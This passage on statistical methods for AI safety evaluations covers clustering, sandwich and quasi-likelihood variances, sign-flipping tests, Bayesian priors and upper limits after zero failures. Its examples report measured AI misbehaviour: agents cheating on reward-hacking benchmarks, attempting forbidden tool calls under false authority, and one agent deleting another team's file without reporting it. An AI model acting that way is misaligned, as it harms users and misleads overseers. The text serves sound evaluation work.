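*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that the decision to cluster should depend on how the sample was drawn and how treatments were assigned. In this framework, correlation within groups is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify clustering. Many analysts cluster whenever it changes their standard errors, which the paper considers a mistake.

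Suppose a safety team draws 2,000 agent sessions at random from a company's log of several million and counts the failures. The ordinary binomial standard error is correct for the log's failure rate, even though sessions from the same customer probably resemble each other, because the sessions are a simple random sample of the log. If the team instead draws 100 customers at random and reads 20 sessions from each, it must cluster the standard error by customer, because a different draw would have replaced sessions 20 at a time. As Abadie and colleagues point out, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the sampling was clustered, and so has to know how the team collected them.

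The way treatments are assigned can also require clustering. If a trial gives each company either AI model A or AI model B for all its staff, the analyst must cluster by company even if the sessions are a random sample. Every session in a company uses the same model, so a peculiarity of the company affects only one side of the comparison.

Unnecessary clustering can make standard errors much too large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million people in the 2000 United States census, with the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia as 52 clusters. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with it. The usual clustered formula treats the 52 clusters as a small sample from a much larger population of states, but the data include every state. Their own estimator accounts for this and gives 0.0035, which is still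 larger than the unclustered figure because college attendance differs between states.

The tasks in V³AST-Bench fall into 18 categories, because each of nine types of risk can come from either the user's request or material the agent finds while working. Failure rates differ between categories, so runs in the same category are correlated. But the designers chose all 18 deliberately, so an error bar for the average over these categories should not treat them as clusters. An error bar meant to cover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed would need to cluster by category, and there would be only 18 clusters.

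There are also intermediate cases. Suppose a company has 50 automated workflows and tests 40 of them ten times each, finding a failure rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5. The rerun standard error is 1.4 points, and the usual clustered one is 4.7. But the company wants the average over its own 50 workflows, so only the ten untested ones add uncertainty beyond rerun noise. This cuts the between-workflow contribution to the variance of the estimate to a fifth and gives a standard error of about 2.4 points.

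The term "new scenarios" also needs a definition. For V³AST-Bench, a language model proposed ten candidate tasks at a time, and a reviewing model scored them on criteria including realism and novelty. Feng and colleagues then calibrated the finished tasks on a small AI model, Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for tasks where it fell into the trap but could complete the harmless version. The clustered standard error applies to new tasks produced by this process. It doesn't indicate how often an agent causes harm in ordinary software work, where traps are presumably much rarer.

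### One task in several harnesses

The standard error of 1.30 points for Opus 4.8 is probably too small, because the 769 combinations come from at most 212 tasks. Clustering by task would correct this. It would also account for correlation between runs of the same combination, because it allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster.

The correction is larger when a task's failure counts are more alike across harnesses. The standard error is about 2.0 points if the counts in two harnesses have a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.5 points if every task has the same count in each harness. For Opus 4.8, the correct standard error is probably between 1.3 and 2.5 points, because Feng and colleagues found that stronger AI models often cause harm on a task in one harness but not in another.

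An analyst could also treat the harness as the sampled unit. For the AI model GLM-5.3, the share of tasks with at least one compromised run was 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent, between 42.7% and 45.5% in three other harnesses, and 77.0% in Codex. The average across the five harnesses has a standard error of 1.6 points if the 1,013 combinations of task and harness are independent, but about 8 points if the harnesses are a random sample of possible harnesses.

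Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, offers a way to choose which observations to treat as independent. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models as graders, an analyst should ask how far a score carries over to other conditions that would have been equally acceptable. For a company that uses Codex, the other four harnesses are not acceptable substitutes, so it should look at the Codex result alone, with an error bar based on tasks. Someone who wants to describe GLM-5.3 in general has only five harnesses to go on, and averaging them hides the most useful fact, that Codex is much worse than the other four.

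### Scenarios from one template

Evaluators often produce many scenarios by adapting a few templates. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six AI models attempted forbidden tool calls, such as a query for confidential patient records. They wrote seven types of scenario, including a false claim of authority and an invented emergency, and adapted each to six domains, including finance, law and education. Each scenario had two wordings, for a total of 84 prompts. They ran each prompt under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use.

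The statistical tests compared the share of safe runs between system prompts, pooling all the runs of an AI model as if they were independent. The published p-values correspond to about 756 runs per AI model and system prompt, or nine runs of each of the 84 prompts (three in each of three monitoring modes). After correction for multiple testing, 16 of 18 comparisons were significant.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that repeated runs are correlated and that their standard errors are therefore too small. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, which left about 84 runs for each AI model and system prompt, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Of the 16 significant results, 13 remained significant, including all six comparisons of the neutral and safety-focused prompts. The other three were the smallest effects of the 16.

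This check removes the correlation between repeated runs but still treats the 84 prompts as independent. Each scenario appears twice in different words, and each template appears in six domains. If an AI model is easily fooled by invented emergencies, this affects all 12 prompts built on the invented-emergency template. Prompts in the same domain also share a set of tools and most of a system prompt.

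To estimate how much this could matter, the calculation below uses the published results for each domain. It treats the change in each domain's results from the neutral to the safety-focused prompt as one independent observation, giving six in total.

| AI model | Average increase in safe runs (points) | Standard error, runs independent | Standard error, domains independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
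| GPT-5.2 | 42.0 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24.2 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.7 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 36.2 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The standard errors grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. The safety-focused prompt increased the share of safe runs for every AI model in every domain, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt. But with only six domains, an effect must be about 5.5 standard errors from zero to be significant after correcting for 18 tests, and only the effects for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 are. The larger standard errors are appropriate for a claim about new domains but too large for a claim about these six alone.

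Clustering by domain leaves out the correlation between scenarios from the same template, since each template is used in every domain. Clustering by template would leave out the correlation between scenarios from the same domain, and it would give only seven clusters, which is too few for reliable sandwich standard errors.

### One judge for all runs

Sometimes all the runs in an evaluation depend on a single shared component, such as the language model that judges which runs count as failures. Clustering by judge then puts every run in one cluster. The estimated failure rate is the value that solves the estimating equation, which makes the residuals sum to exactly zero, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero. It does so even though the data contain no information about how the result would change with a different judge.

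Scoring the same runs again with the same judge does not help much. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) measured how often the judge Qwen3-32B agreed with reference labels on the tool use of AI agents. Agreement varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperature settings, but fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a one-sentence instruction replaced the structured scoring form. The effect of the format differed with another judge and another tested model, so no general correction for it exists. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", having found that each judge graded essays with a characteristic severity that hardly changed with temperature.

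A shared judge's errors distort comparisons less than absolute rates. If the judge misses 30% of the failures of both AI models, A and B, and never reports a failure that did not happen, both rates are too low by the same factor and their ratio is unaffected. But if it misses 10% of A's failures and 40% of B's, perhaps because B describes its actions more innocently, two equally unsafe models appear to differ by a factor of 1.5. AISI's cheating rates depend on one automated monitor, so its errors could distort them in the same ways.

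*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates noise that averages out within a design, such as variation between items or runs, from the effect of fixed choices such as the scoring method. It recommends reporting, alongside the estimate, how the result changes under other reasonable choices. For a safety evaluation, that could mean having a second judge or a person score a random sample of runs from each AI model.

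V³AST-Bench gives each task its own executable test instead of using a common judge. A faulty test affects every run of its task, but clustering by task allows for such faults if they arise independently across tasks.

### One training run per AI model

A single training run creates the same difficulty when the claim is about a training method. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, trained a small language model to cancel planned actions when their justification disappears, for example when someone revokes a budget. One version learned from the original examples and three from an enriched set, each in a single training run. In 34 test cases, the action still had another valid justification, so the model should have kept it. The version trained on the original examples wrongly cancelled 26 of these actions, while the enriched versions each cancelled none or one.

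Noise in the test cases cannot explain such a gap, so these particular versions clearly differ. But Abouzahra does not confidently attribute the difference to the enriched examples, partly because even a large difference across test cases does not show how much results vary between training runs. The study has 14,700 scored records, but half are replays of the other half under a different setting, and each AI model was tested on only 350 scenarios, each under three prompts. Abouzahra states that neither the replays nor the extra prompts create independent scenarios.

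When an AI model is rerun on the same questions, the randomness in its answers is independent from question to question, so an analyst can estimate the variance within each question and add up the results. Wang notes that this fails for training seeds, because one seed affects the answers to all questions together. Wang also compared pairs of AI models that differed only in their training seed. The pairs produced more statistically significant differences than expected by chance on the nq benchmark, and fewer on HellaSwag.

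Suppose that the failure rates of AI models trained with the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that two companies each train one model with their own recipe. If the difference between the two models' failure rates is used to estimate the difference between the recipes, its standard error is at least 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, even with unlimited scenarios. Training four models with each recipe would halve this minimum.

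## What happens with few scenarios

The theory behind the sandwich variance assumes many independent units, but safety evaluations often have few. The tool-call tests in *Mind the GAP* covered only six domains, and a benchmark from December 2026 ranks leading AI models on 25 scenarios. With so few units, the sandwich variance is too small on average and varies a lot from one sample to the next.

### Residuals that are too small

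The sandwich estimates variances from squared residuals, which are too small on average because each fitted mean partly follows the observed count. The *leverage* of a scenario, h, is the amount by which its fitted count rises when its observed count rises by one. Firth explains that in a linear regression with constant variance φ, the expected squared residual is φ(1 − h). For a simple average over n scenarios, h is 1/n, so with ten scenarios the squared residuals are 10% too small on average.

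Multiplying the variance by n/(n − 1) removes this bias. The analyst should also replace 1.96 with the t value, which is 2.26 for ten scenarios. The uncorrected interval then extends 1.96 × √(9/10) = 1.86 corrected standard errors to each side instead of 2.26, so it is 18% shorter than the corrected one.

| Scenarios | Uncorrected interval is shorter by | Coverage of uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
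| 5 | 37% | 85% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 25 | 7% | 93% |
| 100 | 2% | 95% |

These coverages assume that the counts follow a bell curve. Failure counts usually have a long right tail, which tends to lower the coverage further.

An evaluation with many scenarios or deployments can still have few effective units. When an analyst estimates a single failure rate with the quasi-Poisson, each deployment's leverage is its share of the total exposure. Suppose one customer accounts for 60% of all agent sessions and 40 others for 1% each. If the variance is proportional to the mean, the large customer's squared residual averages only 40% of its variance, although that customer is the main source of uncertainty. The expected sandwich variance is then 1 − (0.6² + 40 × 0.01²) = 0.64 of the true variance, and the standard error is about 20% too small. The factor n/(n − 1) is 41/40 here, so it barely helps.

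### A variance estimated from few terms

The second fault of the sandwich estimate is imprecision. Firth's example is n independent Poisson counts, each with mean β. The model-based estimate of the variance of their average is ȳ/n, and the sandwich estimate is Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/n².

The first estimate is as precise as the average count ȳ, whose variance is β/n. The second depends on the average squared deviation, whose variance is approximately (β + 2β²)/n for Poisson counts. Dividing one by the other gives the efficiency of the sandwich relative to the model-based estimate:

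β / (β + 2β²) = 1 / (1 + 2β).

At an average of two failures per scenario, the sandwich variance estimator is 20% as efficient as the model-based one, so it needs five times as many scenarios to estimate the variance equally well. With ten such scenarios, the model-based variance is typically off by about 22% and the sandwich variance by about 50%. At an average of 0.1 failures per scenario, the sandwich's relative efficiency is 83%, so it loses little efficiency when failures are rare.

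This comparison favours the model-based estimate because it assumes that φ is known to be 1. Few evaluators of AI models can assume that. If they estimate φ from the same n counts, quasi-likelihood is no more precise than the sandwich, because the two variance estimates differ only by the factor n/(n − 1).

The advantage of quasi-likelihood comes from estimating one φ for all groups. For bell-shaped counts, an estimate of φ with d degrees of freedom has a relative error of about √(2/d). That is 29% for one AI model with 25 scenarios and 9% for ten AI models, each with its own 25 scenarios. But if the AI models differ in how much their failures cluster, the shared φ will be wrong for most of them, even if it is estimated precisely.

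In 1990 Breslow tested this trade-off by simulating overdispersed counts whose variance was the mean plus a multiple of the squared mean. One analysis used quasi-likelihood with that variance function and estimated the multiple from the data. Its standard errors were approximately unbiased, and its tests had false positive rates close to the intended 5% in samples of moderate size. A plain Poisson analysis gave nearly unbiased coefficients, but its standard errors were seriously wrong. The Poisson analysis with sandwich standard errors worked reasonably well when the sample was large enough, but did worse than quasi-likelihood in small samples. Breslow attributed this to the imprecision of the sandwich variance.

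Breslow's quasi-likelihood analysis had the right form of variance function, which an evaluator can't count on having. The result therefore supports quasi-likelihood in small samples only if there is good reason to trust the variance function, such as earlier data from the same kind of test. The efficiency lost by using the sandwich also depends on the type of data. According to Firth, later simulations by Sharples and Breslow found the sandwich almost as efficient as the model-based estimate for correlated yes/no outcomes.

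Firth also suggests a compromise, which is a weighted average of the two variances:

λ × sandwich + (1 − λ) × model-based,

with λ between 0 and 1. The analyst can choose λ from experience or from the spread of the residuals. This could suit a laboratory that runs the same test suite on every new AI model, because past results would show how well the variance function fits. With a single small evaluation, there is little information from which to choose λ.

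### Corrections for leverage and degrees of freedom

Firth describes two corrections for the bias. One multiplies the whole variance by n/(n − p), where p is the number of fitted parameters. The other divides each squared residual by 1 − h, where h is the observation's leverage, so it enlarges high-leverage residuals the most. In a linear regression with constant variance, the second correction is exact, and the first is exact if every observation also has the same leverage. The second becomes unstable when some h is close to 1, because it multiplies one noisy squared residual by a very large number.

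The two corrections differ when the models have attempted unequal numbers of scenarios. Suppose AI model A has attempted only 3 scenarios and B has attempted 30, and their counts have equal variances. A's leverage is 1/3 and B's is 1/30. The first correction is a factor of only 33/31, which is far too small for A. The second multiplies A's squared residuals by 1.5, which is the correct factor.

Even with the right average variance, most of the uncertainty comes from A's three counts, so 1.96 is much too small a multiplier. Bell and McCaffrey (2002), in *Bias Reduction in Standard Errors for Linear Regression with Multi-Stage Samples*, combined the leverage correction with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom reflect how many observations really determine the standard error. For a difference between two averages, their formula gives

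d = (1/n_A + 1/n_B)² / [1/(n_A²(n_A − 1)) + 1/(n_B²(n_B − 1))].

With 3 scenarios for one AI model and 30 for the other, d is 2.4 instead of the usual n − 2 = 31, and the t value is about 3.7. With ten scenarios for each model, d is 18, which equals n − 2. The coverages below are calculated for bell-shaped counts.

| Sandwich standard error for 3 and 30 scenarios | Multiplier | Coverage of 95% interval |
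|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.96 | 80% |
| Multiplied by √(33/31) | 1.96 | 81% |
| Corrected for leverage | 1.96 | 85% |
| Corrected for leverage | 3.7 | 97% |

The degrees of freedom matter more here than the bias correction. The final interval is slightly too wide, but the others are much too narrow. If the two AI models had equal variances, a pooled variance with a t value of 2.04 would give exactly 95% coverage and a much narrower interval. The final interval is wider because it doesn't assume equal variances.

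Pustejovsky and Tipton (2018), in *Small-Sample Methods for Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation and Hypothesis Testing in Fixed Effects Models*, extended this method to clustered regressions with a separate intercept for each group, and to tests of several coefficients at once. In their simulations, the usual cluster-robust test could reject true hypotheses far too often, while the corrected test stayed close to its intended error rate. Their R package, clubSandwich, calculates the corrections, and an evaluator could use it for a regression that adjusts for the harness and clusters runs by scenario. The corrections rely on an assumed pattern of variances, but an error in this assumption usually matters less than it would for a model-based standard error.

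### Flipping the signs of residuals

*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (Hemerik, Goeman and Finos, 2020) describes another approach, which avoids estimating the variance. It reverses the signs of the terms in the estimating equation at random. If two AI models have the same failure rate, each scenario's term has mean zero, so the reversals show how large the sum of the terms could be by chance.

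To test whether AI models A and B have equal failure rates when every scenario has the same exposure, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Fit a single failure rate to all scenarios and calculate the residuals, yᵢ − ȳ.
2. Multiply each residual by xᵢ − x̄, where xᵢ is 0 for A and 1 for B, and x̄ is the share of scenarios that belong to B.
3. Add up these products to get the observed sum.
4. Give each product a plus or minus sign at random, multiply, and add them up again. Repeat this several thousand times.
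5. The p-value is the share of all sums, including the observed one, that are at least as far from zero as the observed sum.

If the scenarios have repeated runs, each residual is for a scenario's total, so the contributions of all its runs change sign together. Subtracting x̄ in the second step reduces the effect of estimating the common failure rate. Hemerik and colleagues give a general version for regressions with other explanatory variables.

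The imaginary evaluation with 12 failures for A and 36 for B is small enough that we can check every possible sign flip. The average count is 4. Without their common factor of ½, the products are 4, 4, 3, −4, 4 and 1 for A and 0, 4, −1, 7, 2 and 0 for B. All twelve add up to 24. There are 4,096 possible combinations of signs, and 224 of them give a sum at least as far from zero as 24, so the p-value is 224/4,096, or 0.055.

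This version rejects true hypotheses slightly too often in small samples. Fitting the average makes the residuals add up to zero, so they are correlated. Random flips remove that correlation, and the flipped sums therefore tend to vary less than the observed sum. *Inference in generalized linear models with robustness to misspecified variances* (De Santis, Goeman and colleagues, 2022) corrects this by dividing each sum by its own standard deviation, which depends on the signs drawn. In the example, a flip that gives nine of the twelve residuals one sign and three the other has a standard deviation 13% smaller than an evenly balanced flip. With this correction, 246 of the combinations are at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value rises to 0.060.

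| Method | p-value for equal failure rates |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.001 |
| Sign-flipping | 0.055 |
| Sign-flipping, standardised | 0.060 |
| Sandwich, uncorrected | 0.08 |
| Quasi-Poisson with t distribution | 0.10 |
| Sandwich with n − 1 correction and t distribution (6 degrees of freedom) | 0.16 |

Although B failed three times as often, the evidence is weak under every method that allows for overdispersion. The methods' results still differ, which shows how much the choice of method matters with six scenarios per AI model. An evaluator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

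Hemerik and colleagues proved that the basic test is exact in samples of any size if the terms are independent and symmetric around zero. Failure counts are usually skewed, so for them the guarantee holds only in large samples, and the test's accuracy in small samples has to be checked by simulation. Hemerik and colleagues simulated counts with variance μ + μ² 5,000 times and analysed them each time with a Poisson regression. The ordinary Poisson test rejected the true null hypothesis too often. So did the sandwich test, especially at strict significance levels such as 1%. The sign-flipping test's error rate was close to the intended one. With 200 observations, the test remained nearly exact when the regression also left out a variable that affected the counts.

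De Santis and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in each of six settings, with between 25 and 1,000 observations and an intended error rate of 5%. When a Poisson or logistic regression was correct, the standardised test's error rate was close to 5% even with 25 observations, while the sandwich test's error rate approached 5% only slowly. One setting closely resembles a comparison of two AI models with different amounts of clustering. Two groups, one twice as large as the other, had negative binomial counts with different dispersion parameters, but the analyst assumed a single one. As the sample grew, the usual test's error rate settled far from 5%. The standardised test's error rate came much closer, although it moved away from 5% at first before moving back towards it.

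Another method, HulC, splits the sample and combines the separate estimates. Its false positive rate was even closer to 5% in that setting, but it had much less power to detect real effects and could not run with only 25 observations. The standardised sign-flipping test had only slightly less power than the usual test when the usual test's assumptions held.

De Santis and colleagues also tested 20,119 genes for a difference in activity between early and later stages of liver cancer, using counts from 344 patients. They applied the sign-flipping test twice, once with a Poisson and once with a negative binomial variance. The conclusion was the same for 96.1% of genes, so the choice of variance rule had little effect.

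For clustered data, *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) reports simulations with 10, 50 or 100 subjects and 5 to 50 measurements of each. Sign-flipping controlled the error rate in every case. The clustered sandwich did worse with few subjects. A regression with random effects for each subject controlled the error rate only in some cases, even when its structure was correct, but it had more power in large samples.

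A sign-flipping test can't produce small p-values from only a few units. Six domains allow 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The safety-focused prompt in *Mind the GAP* helped in all six domains for every AI model, so each result would have a p-value of 0.031, which is not significant after a correction for 18 tests. With five domains, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.063, so even a single test could not reach the 5% level.

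The sign-flipping test gives a p-value, but a reader usually wants an interval for the rate ratio. An analyst can get one by testing many possible ratios and keeping those the test does not reject. *Robust confidence intervals for generalized linear models* (2026) builds on the same test.

### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against the usual error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues accept them for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but show that they are usually much too narrow for small, specialised ones.

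With few scenarios, the usual 95% interval can contain the true failure rate less than 95% of the time. Suppose an AI model attempts each scenario once and fails each independently with probability 20%. The interval then contains the true rate 88% of the time with 25 scenarios and 93% of the time with 100. Coverage can be much worse when the true rate is near zero.

The binomial variance is correct here because the outcomes are independent and yes/no. The problem is that the analyst estimates the standard error from the same few outcomes as the failure rate. A sample with unusually few failures therefore gives both a low estimate and a short interval, which often misses the true rate. The Wilson interval avoids this by including the failure rates that are compatible with the data, using each rate's own standard error. Its coverage in the example with 25 scenarios is 93%.

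The threshold of a few hundred applies to independent items, so repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios do not count toward it when the claim is about new scenarios.

### Hierarchical models and their priors

AISI researchers have developed a Bayesian alternative for small evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HiBayES*, which covers both question-and-answer benchmarks and tests of agents, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The framework uses *hierarchical* statistical models, in which, as in the beta-binomial, the scenarios' failure rates come from a common distribution. A simple version is

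log[pₛ/(1 − pₛ)] = α + uₛ,

where pₛ is the failure probability in scenario s, α describes a typical scenario, and uₛ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The analyst also specifies *priors*, which are probability distributions for α and τ before seeing the data.

With a common distribution, the estimate for each scenario also uses data from the others. Suppose the average failure rate is 8% and an AI model fails in two of five runs of one scenario. The raw estimate is 40%. With a beta-binomial distribution and a correlation ρ of 0.5 between runs, the best estimate is (0.08 + 2)/(1 + 5), or 35%. If ρ is 0.1, scenarios differ less, and the estimate falls to 19%.

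The prior for τ adds information that a few scenarios can't supply. With five scenarios, five runs each and a true ρ of 0.1, the standard analysis-of-variance estimate of the variation between scenarios would be zero or negative about 36% of the time if the scores were normally distributed. An analyst who replaced a negative estimate with zero would treat all 25 runs as independent. A Bayesian analysis instead averages over all plausible values of τ, so its interval allows for variation between scenarios that the sample didn't show.

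With little data, the result can depend heavily on the prior. A common default for τ is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes values above 3 very unlikely. Claude Opus 4.8's failures on V³AST-Bench were far more polarised than such values imply. A normal distribution of uₛ would need a τ of about 8 to put as many failure probabilities near 0 and 1 as the fitted beta distribution did. Data from hundreds of scenarios would outweigh the prior, but with ten or twenty scenarios the prior could make failures appear much more evenly spread than they are, which would shorten the interval for new scenarios.

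A hierarchical model also assumes the scenarios are interchangeable before testing. If the evaluator knows that some share a template, the statistical model needs another level for templates. The analyst should repeat the analysis with a wider prior for τ and report both results if the interval changes substantially.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, is a good example of a small and influential comparison. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and scores them by the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared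 cache deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated "each variant" five times. At least some scenarios must have had more or fewer than five runs, because five runs of each would make 125 in total and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The two Claude models scored 4.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. We therefore can't tell whether Astra's 0.8% represents one cheating run or several.

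The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. For 125 independent runs, the binomial standard error would be 1.8 points. Either runs of the same scenario were almost uncorrelated, or there were many more than 125 runs, or the interval does not account for the correlation. The calculation below shows how much the correlation would matter with five runs per scenario. It treats the AI models as if each had its own set of scenarios.

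| ρ | φ | Standard error, Astra (0.8%) | Standard error, Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | Standard error, Neon (8.0%) | Gap between Astra and Neon, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.79 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The t value for this comparison is about 2.0. The gap between Astra and Neon is clear if the runs are independent, borderline if they are as correlated as the over-harm results in VirtualCrime (ρ = 0.25), and not significant if they are as correlated as Opus 4.8's runs on V³AST-Bench (ρ = 0.79). The gap between Fable 5.2 and either of the others is less than two standard errors even if the runs are independent. If scenarios in the same environment also resemble each other, there are only 11 independent units, and all these comparisons weaken.

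The benchmark does separate the extremes. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even if every scenario gave the same result in all its runs, each score would have a standard error of only about 10 points, so both are clearly above Astra's. But the 11.9-point difference between these two models could easily be noise.

Detecting the 3.3-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 would take a much larger benchmark. With five runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, Gray Swan would need about 200 scenarios for each AI model to have an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size. Even with unlimited runs per scenario, it would need about 170.

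## Rare failures, zero counts and failures concentrated in one scenario

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, and a test of that size could easily have ended with no failures. With zero failures, neither quasi-likelihood nor the sandwich gives a usable error bar. Each term of the Pearson estimate is a squared residual of zero divided by a fitted variance of zero, so φ̂ is undefined. The sandwich variance of the failure rate is zero, which would imply the evaluator knows the rate exactly. In a comparison with an AI model that did fail, the log rate ratio is infinite.

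### An upper limit after no failures

Suppose an AI model attempts 40 scenarios 25 times each and never fails. The evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate p at which the probability of seeing no failures is 5%. If all 1,000 runs are independent, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the limit is about 0.3%.

If the scenario determines the outcome, all 25 runs of a scenario give the same result, so the evaluation contains only 40 independent results. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%.

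For values of ρ between these extremes, the analyst can divide the number of runs by the design effect. With 25 runs per scenario and the ρ of 0.79 that Claude Opus 4.8 had on V³AST-Bench, the design effect is 20, so the 1,000 runs count as about 50 independent runs and the limit is 5.8%. This is a rough guide, because the probability of seeing no failures depends on more than ρ. The 5.8% limit is about right if a few scenarios fail in 80% of runs and the rest never fail. A beta-binomial distribution with the same ρ has a lower limit, because it includes more scenarios with moderate failure probabilities, and these would probably fail at least once in 25 runs.

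| Assumption about runs of the same scenario | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3% |
| ρ = 0.79, beta-binomial | 3.9% |
| ρ = 0.79, design effect | 5.8% |
| Always the same result | 7.2% |

The 7.2% limit is valid for any ρ, as long as the scenarios are independent. A scenario has no failures only if its first run succeeds, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of no failures in 40 scenarios is therefore at most (1 − p)⁴⁰, however the runs within a scenario are correlated.

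An evaluator who wants a lower limit has to take ρ from other data, because estimating ρ requires comparing the variation between scenarios with the variation within them, and both are zero when nothing has failed. The value can come from earlier AI models that did fail, but the limit depends heavily on which value is used. The design effect gives a limit of 2.1% with ρ = 0.25, as in VirtualCrime, and 6.3% with ρ = 0.87, the highest value on V³AST-Bench. A value from an earlier model can also be out of date, because ρ rises if a developer fixes only an AI model's occasional failures.

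The formulas work again once there is a single failure, but one failure can't show whether failures cluster. If one of n scenarios has a count of 1 and the others have zero, the squared deviations add up to 1 − 1/n. Dividing by the mean, 1/n, and then by n − 1 gives φ̂ = 1 exactly, whatever the true φ is.

For the same reason, adding an artificial failure to a zero count is not a good solution. In the example with 40 scenarios, one added failure would give an estimated rate of 0.1%, a standard error of 1 on the log scale and an upper limit of 0.7%, a tenth of the limit that is valid for any ρ. In *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls*, Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen (2026) add one count to a randomly chosen cluster when a category is empty so that they can fit their model, but they do this only in simulated datasets, where it is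 a reasonable convenience.

An analyst can compare a model that never failed with one that did by counting failing scenarios instead of estimating a ratio. Suppose model B attempts 40 other scenarios of the same kind and fails at least once in five of them. If the two models were equally safe, the probability that all five failing scenarios belonged to B would be 2.7%, so the two-sided p-value is 0.055. With six failing scenarios, the p-value would be 0.026. The number of failed runs within a failing scenario does not affect this test.

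### Estimating φ from sparse counts

The Pearson estimate becomes unreliable well before the count reaches zero. It divides each squared residual by the fitted variance, so a single failure in a deployment with an expected count near zero can dominate the average. If the expected count is 0.05, a deployment adds 0.05 to the sum when it has no failures and about 18 (0.95²/0.05) when it has one. For Poisson counts with mean μ, each term has a variance of 2 + 1/μ, which is 22 at a mean of 0.05 but only 2.2 at a mean of 5. Wood warns of this problem in *Scale parameter estimation in GAMs*, part of the documentation for the R package mgcv, and recommends a correction by the statistician David Fletcher.

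Fletcher (2012), in *Estimating overdispersion when fitting a generalized linear model to sparse data*, divides the Pearson estimate by a second quantity that reacts to the same surprises:

φ̂_F = φ̂ / (1 + s̄), where s̄ = (1/n) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)/μ̂ᵢ

for the quasi-Poisson. An unexpected failure in a small deployment raises both φ̂ and s̄, so the division removes most of the jump.

In an imaginary set of 20 deployments, ten last 1 hour, ten last 99 hours, and there are 50 failures in total. The failure rate is 0.05 per hour, so the expected count is 0.05 for each short deployment and 4.95 for each long one. The long deployments have 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 failures, and the remaining failure is in a short one. Moving that failure to a long deployment with a count of 5 does not change the estimated rate, but it greatly changes the Pearson estimate.

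| Location of the fiftieth failure | Pearson φ̂ | Fletcher φ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Short deployment | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Long deployment | 0.56 | 1.11 |

Fletcher showed that the new estimator has a smaller variance than the Pearson estimate if the counts meet a condition on their third moment, which describes skewness, and conjectured that count and binomial data usually meet it. In a 2015 message to R's developers, *Estimating overdispersion when using glm for count and binomial data*, Fletcher added that the two estimates are almost identical when the data are not sparse, so the correction has little downside. A genetics paper, *Detecting differentially methylated regions in bisulfite sequencing data using quasi-binomial mixed models* (2021), uses the binomial version. In its simulations, this version was unbiased, while a likelihood-based estimate of φ could be considerably biased.

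A simpler approach is to leave out the observations with the lowest expected counts when estimating φ. *Estimating Abundance from Counts in Large Data Sets of Irregularly-Spaced Plots* (2014) includes this as one of its options. In the example, the average over the long deployments alone is about 1 in both cases.

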